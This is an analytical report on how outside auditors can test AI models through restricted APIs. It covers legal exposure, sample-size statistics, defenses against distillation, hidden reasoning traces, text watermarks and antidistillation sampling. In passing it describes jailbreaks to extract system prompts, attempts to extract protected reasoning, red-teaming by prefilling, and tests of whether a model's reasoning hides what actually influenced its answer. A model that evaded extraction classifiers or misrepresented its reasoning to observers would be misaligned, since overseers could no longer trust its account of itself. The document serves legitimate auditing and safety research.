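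The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these requests, accepted the Register's conclusions on accounts and rate limits. But it thought a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the model had been trained to keep secret would be circumventing a lock. It also argued that Section 1201 can deter people who have already decided to risk a breach of contract, because its penalties may be higher. NTIA supported an exemption that wouldn't have required the company's consent. The Register had serious reservations about authorizing people to use other companies' servers without permission, partly because running AI models is expensive.

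IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, saying the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Hacking Policy Council had asked for such a statement as well as an exemption. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, two of its advocates say that researchers threatened under Section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning.

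They would be unwise to rely on it too heavily. The Register hedged most of her conclusions with phrases such as "on this record", and a court could disagree with her. She also wrote that she was not approving the conduct. Of the techniques the Center lists as falling outside Section 1201, opening a new account after a ban is the most likely to violate the CFAA.

### Later rulings and the 2027 round

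Courts have since considered two other ways of controlling automated access, with different results so far. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that OpenAI had not violated Section 1201 by ignoring a website's robots.txt file (Sookman, 2025). The file states that automated programs should stay away but doesn't block them. In the other case, Reddit accuses Perplexity and the search-data company SerpApi of bypassing Google's SearchGuard, which is meant to keep automated programs out of Google's search results, to collect text from Reddit. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let the access-control claims continue.

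The decision settles only that Reddit's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. It still makes IP rotation look riskier than it did in 2024, at least for an auditor who uses it to get past a bot detector on a chatbot's website. But unlike most Reddit posts, most chatbot answers aren't human writing, so a developer would still have to identify a copyrighted work behind the barrier. Anthropic would face the same problem if someone decrypted the reasoning traces it returns to API users. Section 1201 names decryption as one of the acts it covers, but a trace written by a model may not be a protected work.

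The Register invited AI researchers to try again in the next round if they had better evidence. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that on October 28 the Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) counts 25 petitions and mentions classes for captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. There is no clear sign of a new request for AI research, but neither account lists all ten classes, so one could be among the rest. Supporters of the proposed classes have until December 7 to submit their evidence. Any exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, and researchers who missed the August deadline will probably have to wait for the following round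 of petitions.

### Protection for security research

The Office intends to renew an existing exemption for good-faith security research. The exemption covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the computer's owner or operator. An auditor may be able to use it to test a model running on her own machine, but she would need the developer's consent to test a hosted model.

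The Justice Department borrowed much of this exemption's wording in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security researchers. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve the safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users.

A chatbot that gives women worse medical advice may be harmful without having a security flaw, because it may be working as its developer designed it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that existing protections may therefore not cover research on discrimination, toxicity and inaccuracy. In the 2024 proceeding, NTIA suggested reading "security flaw" broadly enough to include biased output. The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand the security exemption. Safety testing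 falls in between, since a jailbreak that makes a model write malware looks like a vulnerability, but a model that encourages self-harm unprompted is harder to fit into the definition.

Another part of the 2022 policy gives bias auditors some protection. The Department said that breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, was not enough for a federal charge. That would also seem to cover someone who creates fictional customers to test a chatbot. The protection doesn't extend to an auditor who ignores a clear written order to stay away, because under the policy such an order withdraws permission.

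The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and the Department can change it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a developer from suing. After the Copyright Office's refusal, the Center reported that the Department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. For now, an auditor whose work isn't security research has to rely on the courts' narrow reading of the CFAA or on a developer's promise not to sue.

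## What can an auditor detect through a restricted interface?

An auditor with a valid account and no legal trouble can still learn only from what the API lets her collect. Spending caps limit the number of answers she can get, and developers withhold information that would let her learn more from each one. She can find common problems with few requests if they show up in the final answer. Rare failures and small differences between groups take tens of thousands of requests to detect, and even with more requests she may not learn why a model answered as it did.

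### Rare failures

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question with probability *p*. If an auditor asks *n* times and the answers are independent, the chance that she never sees a dangerous one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, that number must be 5 percent or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

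The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. A failure that happens once in 10,000 answers therefore takes about 30,000 requests to find. Even a failure this rare can matter, because a service that answers 100 million questions a day would produce it 10,000 times.

An auditor who sends 1,000 requests and sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, a bound given by what statisticians call the rule of three. If she does find a failure, she still needs about 96 of them to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value with the same confidence. If the true rate is one in 10,000, that takes nearly a million requests.

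In practice, the answers are rarely independent. An auditor might write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If a few scenarios cause most of the failures, she learns little from the repeats about scenarios she didn't write. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, her 30,000 answers provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

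Red-teamers need far fewer requests because they look for prompts that make the model fail more often. If a better prompt raises the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, 300 requests will probably produce at least one failure. A ban on jailbreaking can therefore hurt a red-teamer more than a cap on requests does. A failure found this way shows that the model can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users.

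### Small differences between groups

A bias auditor usually sees plenty of failures but has to compare two rates. Suppose a medical chatbot wrongly tells 10 percent of men to stay at home, and 11 percent of women. The auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap where none exists. She also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of answers she needs from each group is roughly

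$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0900+0.0979)}{0.01^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With only 6,900 answers per group, the auditor could measure the gap to within one percentage point but would miss a real one-point gap about half the time.

One comparison takes about 29,400 answers. If the auditor also compares two age groups, two races, two religions and two dialects of English, the five comparisons take about 147,000. Testing each at the 5 percent level gives her up to a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. Using a 1 percent level for each would reduce that chance but raise the total to about 219,000 answers.

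The size of the gap affects the required sample size most, because the formula squares it. Distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent takes only about 680 answers per group. A small research budget is enough to expose gross discrimination, but an audit that finds nothing may have missed a smaller gap that affects many thousands of people.

Better study designs can also reduce the number of answers an auditor needs. If she varies all five traits in every request, she can use the same 29,400 answers for all five comparisons, though she would need more to learn whether, for example, age matters only for women. She can also send each question twice and change only the patient's name. If the two answers differ in 5 percent of the pairs, about 3,900 pairs are enough to detect a one-point gap, because most of the variation comes from the question and cancels out. But matched pairs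 make her traffic even more repetitive.

### Why audit traffic looks like distillation

The 147,000 answers in the five-comparison audit nearly equal the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The campaigns Anthropic described in September were far larger, so total volume would now distinguish most audits from most campaigns. But to measure a campaign's total volume, a developer first has to work out which accounts belong to it. In February, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account. An auditor who runs the whole study from one account sends more than 200 times as many. Accounts vary a lot around that average, but an honest auditor who follows the rule against spreading requests over several accounts can look more extreme than a typical fraudulent account.

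Auditors' prompts can also resemble DeepSeek's in content. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. Auditors also use strong models to grade transcripts, because a set of 147,000 medical answers, for example, is too large to read by hand. DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. An auditor might do that to check whether a model's explanation of a decision matches what actually changed it. In other prompts, DeepSeek requested censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, subjects that a study of political censorship would also cover.

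Anthropic also noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. Several members of a university laboratory could produce all three by running the same script every night and paying with the department's card.

A developer could use two differences to tell auditors from distillers. A distiller wants varied training examples and gains little from asking the same question thousands of times, while an auditor estimating how often a model behaves a certain way needs those repeats. An auditor can also name her university and show her research plan. A detector that looks only for volume and repeated structure would miss both differences.

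### Speed and money

The speed limits are high enough for most audits, but the monthly spending caps are tighter. The table uses Anthropic's published limits for its entry-level Start tier and the prices in its *Release notes*, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and half as much for Claude Opus 5.5. It assumes 200 tokens per prompt and 1,000 per answer, including hidden reasoning, which Anthropic bills as output.

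| Audit | Model | Cost | Time at the output limit | Calendar months under a $500 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-10,000 failure (30,000 answers) | Fable 5.2 | $1,250 | 5 hours | 3 |
| One-in-10,000 failure (30,000 answers) | Opus 5.5 | $620 | 1¼ hours | 2 |
| Five bias comparisons (147,000 answers) | Fable 5.2 | $6,100 | 24½ hours | 13 |
| Five bias comparisons (147,000 answers) | Opus 5.5 | $3,100 | 6 hours | 7 |

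A university could afford any of these audits, but without a higher cap, the largest would take over a year instead of a day. The model might be retired before the audit finished. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and a year later it gave customers two months' notice that it would retire the model on November 30, 2026.

The next tier, Build, has a $1,000 cap, so the largest audit would still take seven months. The Scale tier's $200,000 cap wouldn't restrict it. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, based on an organization's usage history and "account standing", and lets customers ask for an increase. The limits therefore most restrict groups doing their first audit and groups whose earlier tests have damaged their standing.

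A separate "ramp limit" restricts how fast usage can grow. An account that goes from almost nothing to thousands of requests a minute can receive errors even if it is within its normal limits. Anthropic exempts its batch service, which accepts up to 100,000 requests in one file. That service works well for a bias audit made of independent questions but is poorly suited to red-teaming, because a red-teamer writes each prompt after reading the last answer.

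### Token probabilities

Auditors would need far fewer requests if they could see the probabilities from which a model draws its words. Suppose a chatbot must answer yes or no when asked whether a patient needs urgent care. An auditor who can see the probabilities could ask once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and find that the probability of "yes" is 10 percent for the man and 11 percent for the woman. Two requests are enough to measure the gap for that patient. Showing that the gap is general would still require a range of patients, but 100 cases would take only 200 requests.

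Developers have a security reason to restrict access to the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used these scores to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. That layer turns an internal list of numbers, perhaps a few thousand long, into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. With enough sets of scores, the researchers could work out the length of the list, and then the layer itself up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

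Losing the probabilities matters most for models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first may have almost decided by the time it writes "yes", so the probability of that word is weak evidence of how often a fresh attempt would end the same way. The auditor has to sample many reasoning traces to find that out anyway. Probabilities also help less with long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways and each exact wording has a tiny probability.

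Developers can also take away auditors' control over sampling. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and auditors often lower it so that a second team will get similar answers. According to Anthropic, requests that set the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Auditors who use that model may have to accept its default randomness and collect enough answers to average it out.

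### Reasoning traces

Some audits test whether a model is honest about how it reached an answer. An auditor might give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that a professor favors option C. If the answer changes to C, the note probably influenced it. The auditor then reads the reasoning trace to see whether the model acknowledged the note or invented another justification.

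If the developer hides the trace, the auditor can still test whether the professor's note changes the model's answer, but she can't see what the model wrote about the note while working. A summary written by another model is an unreliable substitute. If the summarizer leaves out the note in 20 percent of cases, a model that always mentions the note in its trace will appear to omit it 20 percent of the time.

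In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), software blogger Andrew O'Shei argues against hiding reasoning traces. He says customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an automated agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. He accepts that traces aren't always reliable. This makes them weaker evidence of what a model "really" thought, but they can still give an auditor a reason to look more closely at one conversation out of thousands.

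Researchers have already lost access to some models' reasoning. Google initially showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models but soon hid it. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks Google probably hid it because it feared distillation, and notes that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini.

Auditors can instead study models whose weights anyone can download. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), a study of whether users can expose hidden reasoning, ran its trace experiments only on such models because major providers restrict this work on closed commercial ones. This is direct evidence that contract terms narrowed a published study. The models it left out are the ones whose developers rely on hiding the reasoning.

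Developers can also let selected outsiders do the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research, a testing organization, and by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute also evaluated the model's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehavior, for instance by reading the model's reasoning. Such work can be rigorous, but an auditor with an ordinary account can't repeat any part that needs the raw reasoning traces.

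### Editing a conversation

Anthropic's rule on preserved thinking stops auditors from changing a patient's name in an earlier message while keeping the original reasoning trace, but whether it applies depends on the model and when the account was created. It covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. A research group with an older account can therefore run an editing experiment on Opus 5.5 that a group with an account opened in September 2026 cannot repeat exactly.

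If the newer group drops the trace from the edited conversation, it must also drop it from the original. Otherwise it would be comparing a model that has access to its earlier reasoning with one that doesn't, and might mistake the difference for bias. The API reports which traces it dropped, so a careful auditor can catch this mismatch. Anthropic warns that dropping traces can greatly increase output tokens, which raises the cost.

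Rerunning both conversations from the beginning keeps the model's reasoning but measures a slightly different effect. Editing the patient's name in an existing conversation isolates the name's effect on the last answer. In a rerun, the name can also change the model's follow-up questions and everything it writes afterwards. This is closer to what two real patients would experience, but the results are noisier, and a ten-turn conversation takes ten responses, compared with one for an edit.

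Sharing a conversation with another team has also become harder. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a reasoning trace, or a linked account, can use that trace. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and stops banned distillers from moving the traces they collected to new accounts. A second team can read the messages that the first team publishes, but if it continues the conversation, Anthropic's system silently leaves out the reasoning. On some other models, including Opus 5.5, the API can leave out a trace if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing, so suspending an auditor could make her saved conversations less useful to the people checking her work.

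OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. When a user edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed, according to O'Shei. He also reports that OpenAI's systems now scan for leaked reasoning in the instructions a model sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier turns succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. An outsider checking the second figure would need about 1,500 attempts for a good chance of seeing one success. The outsider would also need permission first, because OpenAI's terms forbid getting around its safeguards to extract protected reasoning.

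### Starting the model's reply

Some APIs let a user write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. In an example from Anthropic's *Messages* documentation, the user asks for the Greek name for the sun and begins the reply with "The best answer is (", so the model's next token is likely to be a letter. Bias auditors can use prefilling to get a clear choice from a model that would otherwise hedge. Red-teamers use it to test whether a model's refusals depend too heavily on its opening words.

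Anthropic lists prefilling among the features that can cause an error on Haiku 5.5. It presents this as a compatibility change for programmers, not as a defense against distillation, but it affects an audit the same way such a defense would.

Through a restricted interface, an auditor usually replaces a bias test with a prompt that asks for a one-letter answer. The model may not give one. The auditor should count "no clear answer" as a separate result, because if the model declines to choose more often for women than for men, discarding those cases removes part of the difference she is looking for. For tests of how firmly a model refuses, an ordinary request is a poor substitute, and the closest alternatives are a downloadable model or an arrangement with the developer.

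### The October 2026 defenses

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, combines several of these measures. The company says early evidence suggests that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. The details below come from a Chinese financial press report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

Anthropic considers the reasoning more valuable to distillers than the final answers. To measure the difference, it trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent. OpenAI found a gap in the same direction when it trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O'Shei.

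This is good evidence that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective. It also shows that a student model trained on summaries can still do well, though the share of the benefit that summaries preserve depends on how good the student was before training. Auditors most need to know how the benefit grows with the number of traces. A study of honesty might need a few thousand, and giving those to a known research group is much less risky than letting anonymous accounts collect millions.

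The defenses have three layers. The first limits editing and sharing of reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 puts the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags, below 0.1 percent, close to that of the safeguards against biological weapons.

The third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. On September 24, Anthropic also resumed charging for requests that its systems refuse before the model writes anything, in three categories with few false positives: biology, reasoning extraction and one labeled "frontier_llm". It still doesn't charge for such refusals in other categories.

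The charge for refused requests will rarely stop an audit. If a refused request is billed only for its input tokens, 30,000 refusals of a 200-token prompt to Fable 5.2 cost $48. Testing long agent transcripts is more expensive, at 80 cents for each refusal of a 100,000-token transcript. Tighter limits could do more damage because they slow down every other study on the same account. Suspension would be worse. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack, 许 reports. A developer that acts so quickly has little time to ask an auditor about her work.

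Anthropic reportedly gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens. The company acknowledges that its defenses against distillation inconvenience some legitimate customers. It wants other developers to adopt similar measures because distillers can otherwise move to less protected models. If other developers do so, auditors will face the same obstacles at those companies too.

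### What a false-positive rate means for auditors

A false-positive rate below 0.1 percent is probably reassuring for most customers, but it may not reflect how often the classifier blocks auditors. If Anthropic measured the rate on ordinary traffic, most of the requests came from people writing code, drafting emails and summarizing documents. If auditors sent one in every 100,000 legitimate requests, the classifier could block all of theirs and the overall rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

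Auditors also send more requests than most people. If a classifier flags exactly 0.1 percent of requests, someone who sends 100 has about a 10 percent chance of being flagged at least once. An auditor who sends 147,000 should expect about 147 flags, even if her requests are no more suspicious than anyone else's. Those flags could make her account look like one that keeps making prohibited requests. They are likely to cluster, because a classifier that flags one version of a template will probably flag the others.

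The classifier is meant to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and an auditor who asks a model to write out its reasoning is making one. If Anthropic labels her request by what she asked for, blocking it counts as a correct detection, not a false positive. A classifier with no false positives could then block every audit of this kind, because the published rate would only count mistakes about what users asked for, regardless of why they asked.

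Blocked requests can distort an audit's results. Suppose an auditor is looking for a one-point gap between two groups' failure rates, and the classifier blocks 2 percent of her questions in each group. The blocked answers could all have been failures in one group and successes in the other, which would shift the gap by two points in either direction. She can count a block as an outcome if she is measuring what customers experience, but to measure how the model itself behaves, she has to report the full range of possible gaps.

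Anthropic could measure the effect by running the classifier on prompts from published audits and reporting how many it blocks, separately from the rate for ordinary customers. It could also test the systems that decide which accounts to ban, since one mistaken ban can end an audit. Anthropic could run both tests without revealing how the detectors work.

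## Do watermarks and altered outputs distort an audit?

When a classifier blocks a request, the auditor can usually see that something went wrong. Watermarks and antidistillation methods are harder to notice because they change how the model picks its words but still let it answer. A watermark lets someone recognize the text later, while antidistillation makes the text less useful for training another model. Watermarks probably do little harm to an audit that uses many different prompts, but they can mislead an auditor who repeats one prompt many times. Antidistillation is a bigger threat because it can add mistakes and even refusals that the unaltered model wouldn't produce.

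### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model writes each token, the software uses the previous token and a key to seed a random number generator. The generator picks a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list", and the rest form the "red list". The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token, and the model draws its next token as usual. That token changes the seed, so the lists change at the next step.

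Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by *e* to the power δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If many tokens are plausible, the model will mostly produce green ones. If one token is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", adding δ makes little difference.

Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Suppose γ is 0.25 and a 200-token answer contains 90 green tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 50. With *G* for the number of green tokens and *T* for the total, the test is

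$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}=\frac{90-50}{\sqrt{200\times 0.25\times 0.75}}\approx 6.5$$

Unmarked text would score this high about once in 30 billion tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating text that scores above 4 as watermarked, which in theory wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In one of their tests on 200-token passages, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, this threshold detected 98.4 percent of the marked text. Most of the missed passages left the model little choice of words, such as text it had memorized.

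### How the mark can shift a result

The medical chatbot from the earlier example must answer "yes" or "no" when asked about urgent care, and it says yes for 10 percent of men and 11 percent of women. The table shows how a watermark with δ = 2 changes those rates.

| Color of the two words | Yes, man | Yes, woman | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 10.0% | 11.0% | 1.0 |
| "Yes" green, "no" red | 45.1% | 47.7% | 2.6 |
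| "Yes" red, "no" green | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.2 |

Sending more requests doesn't help, because the same token comes before the answer every time and produces the same lists. Averaging over all possible lists wouldn't fully solve the problem. With γ at 0.25, the man's average would be about 15 percent, because the boost adds more than the penalty takes away.

Some schemes compute the seed from several earlier tokens. If the patient's name is one of them, the man and the woman can get different lists, and the auditor could find a gap of more than 40 points between two patients whom the unmarked model treats identically. Using many names would turn most of that false gap into noise. The problem is much smaller if the model writes out its reasoning or an explanation before its answer, because the words before the answer vary from one attempt to the next.

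### Schemes that preserve the average

Other watermarks leave the probability of each answer unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The Gumbel scheme, proposed by computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replaces the random numbers used to choose each token with numbers calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. But with one fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same answer, so an auditor who sends a prompt 100 times collects only one sample.

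*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents Google's version, SynthID-Text, which works like a knockout tournament. The model draws a set of candidate tokens using its normal probabilities. The software uses the key and the previous four tokens to give each candidate a random score of 0 or 1. It compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. The winners go on to another round with new scores, and the last one left becomes the next token. Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments. A detector recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is suspiciously high.

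In a single round, a "yes" with a 10 percent probability wins 19 percent of the time if it has the higher score, 1 percent if it has the lower score, and 10 percent if the scores are equal. These average out to 10 percent over all keys, but an auditor is testing a model with only one key. If she repeats the same question, the model's answers will be skewed in the same direction each time, and more rounds increase the skew.

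Google's usual watermark configuration preserves the probabilities of any single response, on average, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it makes responses to the same prompt less diverse. This reduces an auditor's effective sample size. If the watermark created a correlation of only 0.02 among 100 repeats of each prompt, 30,000 answers would provide about as much information as 10,000 independent ones.

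Developers could fix this by having the system keep a record of the contexts it has already used and leave out the watermark when one recurs. In most of Google's experiments, that record covered only one response. Keeping it for longer would make repeated responses to a prompt more independent, but would also make the watermark harder to detect and take more computing power. Auditors can reduce the problem by writing more prompts and repeating each one less often. The wording needs to differ near the end of the prompt, because SynthID-Text bases the watermark for each token on only the previous four.

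### Experiments on safety behavior

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether watermarks change how safely models behave. They compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using the green-list and Gumbel schemes. In the main experiments, on four of the models, both watermarks lowered every model's truthfulness on a standard set of questions, as judged by GPT-4o mini, and the green-list scheme lowered it more.

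They also counted both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The effects differed between models.

| Model | Watermark | Refusals of harmless requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Green list | up 14.2% | down |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel | up 43.5% | down |
| Qwen2-7B | Green list | down 7.0% | up 1.2% |
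| Qwen2-7B | Gumbel | down 9.1% | up 3.9% |

With watermarking, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused harmless requests about as often as before but gave more unsafe answers. An auditor who counted only unsafe answers would have concluded that watermarking made Phi-3-Mini safer, when the model had become more likely to refuse anything that sounded risky.

The 43.5 percent figure is surprising, since the Gumbel scheme shouldn't change a model's behavior on average. Verma and colleagues point out that it still limits the randomness of sampling, which changes the answers a model gives. But over a large set of different questions, most of those changes should cancel out. The cause may be that chat software usually ends every prompt with the same few tokens. If the seed depends only on those, the scheme uses the same random numbers to choose the first word of every answer, and that word often determines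 whether a refusal follows. A different key might then have had the opposite effect on Phi-3-Mini, so anyone repeating the experiment should try several keys.

Google's tests were more reassuring. The company sent watermarked answers to some Gemini users and unmarked ones to others, and compared about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percent and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 percent, both well within the range expected by chance. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference. These are good tests of ordinary quality, but user ratings wouldn't reveal a change in how a model handles rare, dangerous requests.

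Verma and colleagues also found a remedy that requires fairly little extra computation. If the system generates two to four watermarked answers and a separate model picks the best, truthfulness and safety return to roughly their original levels or better, and the watermark remains about as easy to detect. The Gumbel scheme must be modified for this, because the original would produce the same answer each time.

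If every user receives marked text, an auditor who wants to know how the product behaves should test marked text. The watermark becomes a problem if she attributes its effects to the model's training or assumes her results apply to a version without it. A developer could also change the watermark's key without releasing a new model, so two teams testing what they believe is the same version could get different results.

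### Which systems use text watermarks

Dathathri and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was watermarking the responses of its Gemini and Gemini Advanced chatbots. An auditor who uses Google's API can't assume from this that her samples carry the same watermark. Google also released the watermarking tool to other developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

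Text watermarks should now be spreading because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks to the outputs and make them detectable as AI-generated. This duty took effect on August 2, 2026, for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, calls for a watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens.

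The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the code's section on marking. Signing is a commitment and doesn't prove that each company's products already use a text watermark. The code also allows other marking methods if a company can show they work at least as well.

The duty applies to finished AI systems, and the code only encourages developers to build watermarks into the underlying models. A company could therefore mark text in its chat app but not in its API. An auditor who compared the two might mistake the watermark's effects for a difference between models. She could run the developer's detector on some long answers from each to help check whether only one is watermarked.

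### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) also changes how a model chooses tokens, but aims to harm any student model that trains on the text. The developer can't know which student a copier will use, so it substitutes a small model of its own, called a proxy. It works out which slight change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, and saves a copy with that change.

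At each step, the software compares how likely the original proxy and the worsened copy are to produce each possible token. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability, training on that token would tend to make a student worse in the same way. The software gives such tokens a bonus:

$$P(x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\log P_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\frac{\log P_{\text{worse}}(x)-\log P_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

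Here τ is the temperature, ε is the size of the change to the proxy, and λ controls the strength of the bonus. The teacher samples normally when λ is zero.

Savani and colleagues tested this on math problems, with a student from a different model family than the proxy. They found settings that kept the teacher at 70 percent accuracy but made the student worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers. To harm the student as much by making the teacher's choices more random, they had to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent.

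The sample transcripts show what a user might see. At a setting where the teacher was 82 percent accurate, the reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet looks normal, but the answer calls her "Stingy Betty". At 71 percent, the reasoning about a painter's sales starts with the word "fiber" repeated several times, then contains an apology that the model isn't designed to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution. At 28 percent, much of the reasoning is gibberish in more than one language.

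Altering outputs may not provide much protection in return. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on altered answers and then gave them reinforcement learning. The three levels of alteration they tested reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its original level. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder levels did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The strongest alteration did lasting damage to the students, but it also weakened the teacher so much that there was little reason to copy it.

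These experiments used small models and math problems, so larger models might respond differently. But Javaheri and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across groups of related requests, which could easily flag a large audit.

Other researchers are trying to make alteration more effective or less obvious. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports a method that reduces student accuracy by up to 61.3 percent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) presents alterations meant to be harder to detect. *DistillGuard* tests paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites each answer before the user sees it. The covert method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* changes the model's internal activations to alter its style and is meant to keep the final answer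 correct.

### What an auditor of altered answers would measure

If a developer alters everyone's answers, an audit still measures the product that people use, though the results may not describe the original model. If the developer alters only the answers sent to suspected distillers, as three American security agencies have recommended, an auditor flagged as a suspect tests the altered answers, and her results may be wrong for other users.

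Altered outputs could distort an audit substantially. Suppose a medical chatbot normally gives correct advice 90 percent of the time, but alteration lowers this to 81 percent. The auditor would report an error rate of 19 percent, while ordinary users experience 10 percent. Suppose also that she tested all the cases with male patients first, and the system began altering its answers before she reached the female patients. She would then find a nine-point gap in accuracy between the sexes, caused entirely by the alteration.

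She can protect against that mistake by shuffling the order of her requests. She can also mix in control questions with known answers and watch for a drop in accuracy. With the same 80 percent power, about 240 control questions before a flag and 240 after it would reveal a fall from 90 to 81 percent. But control questions wouldn't detect a method that preserves correct answers and changes only the style or reasoning.

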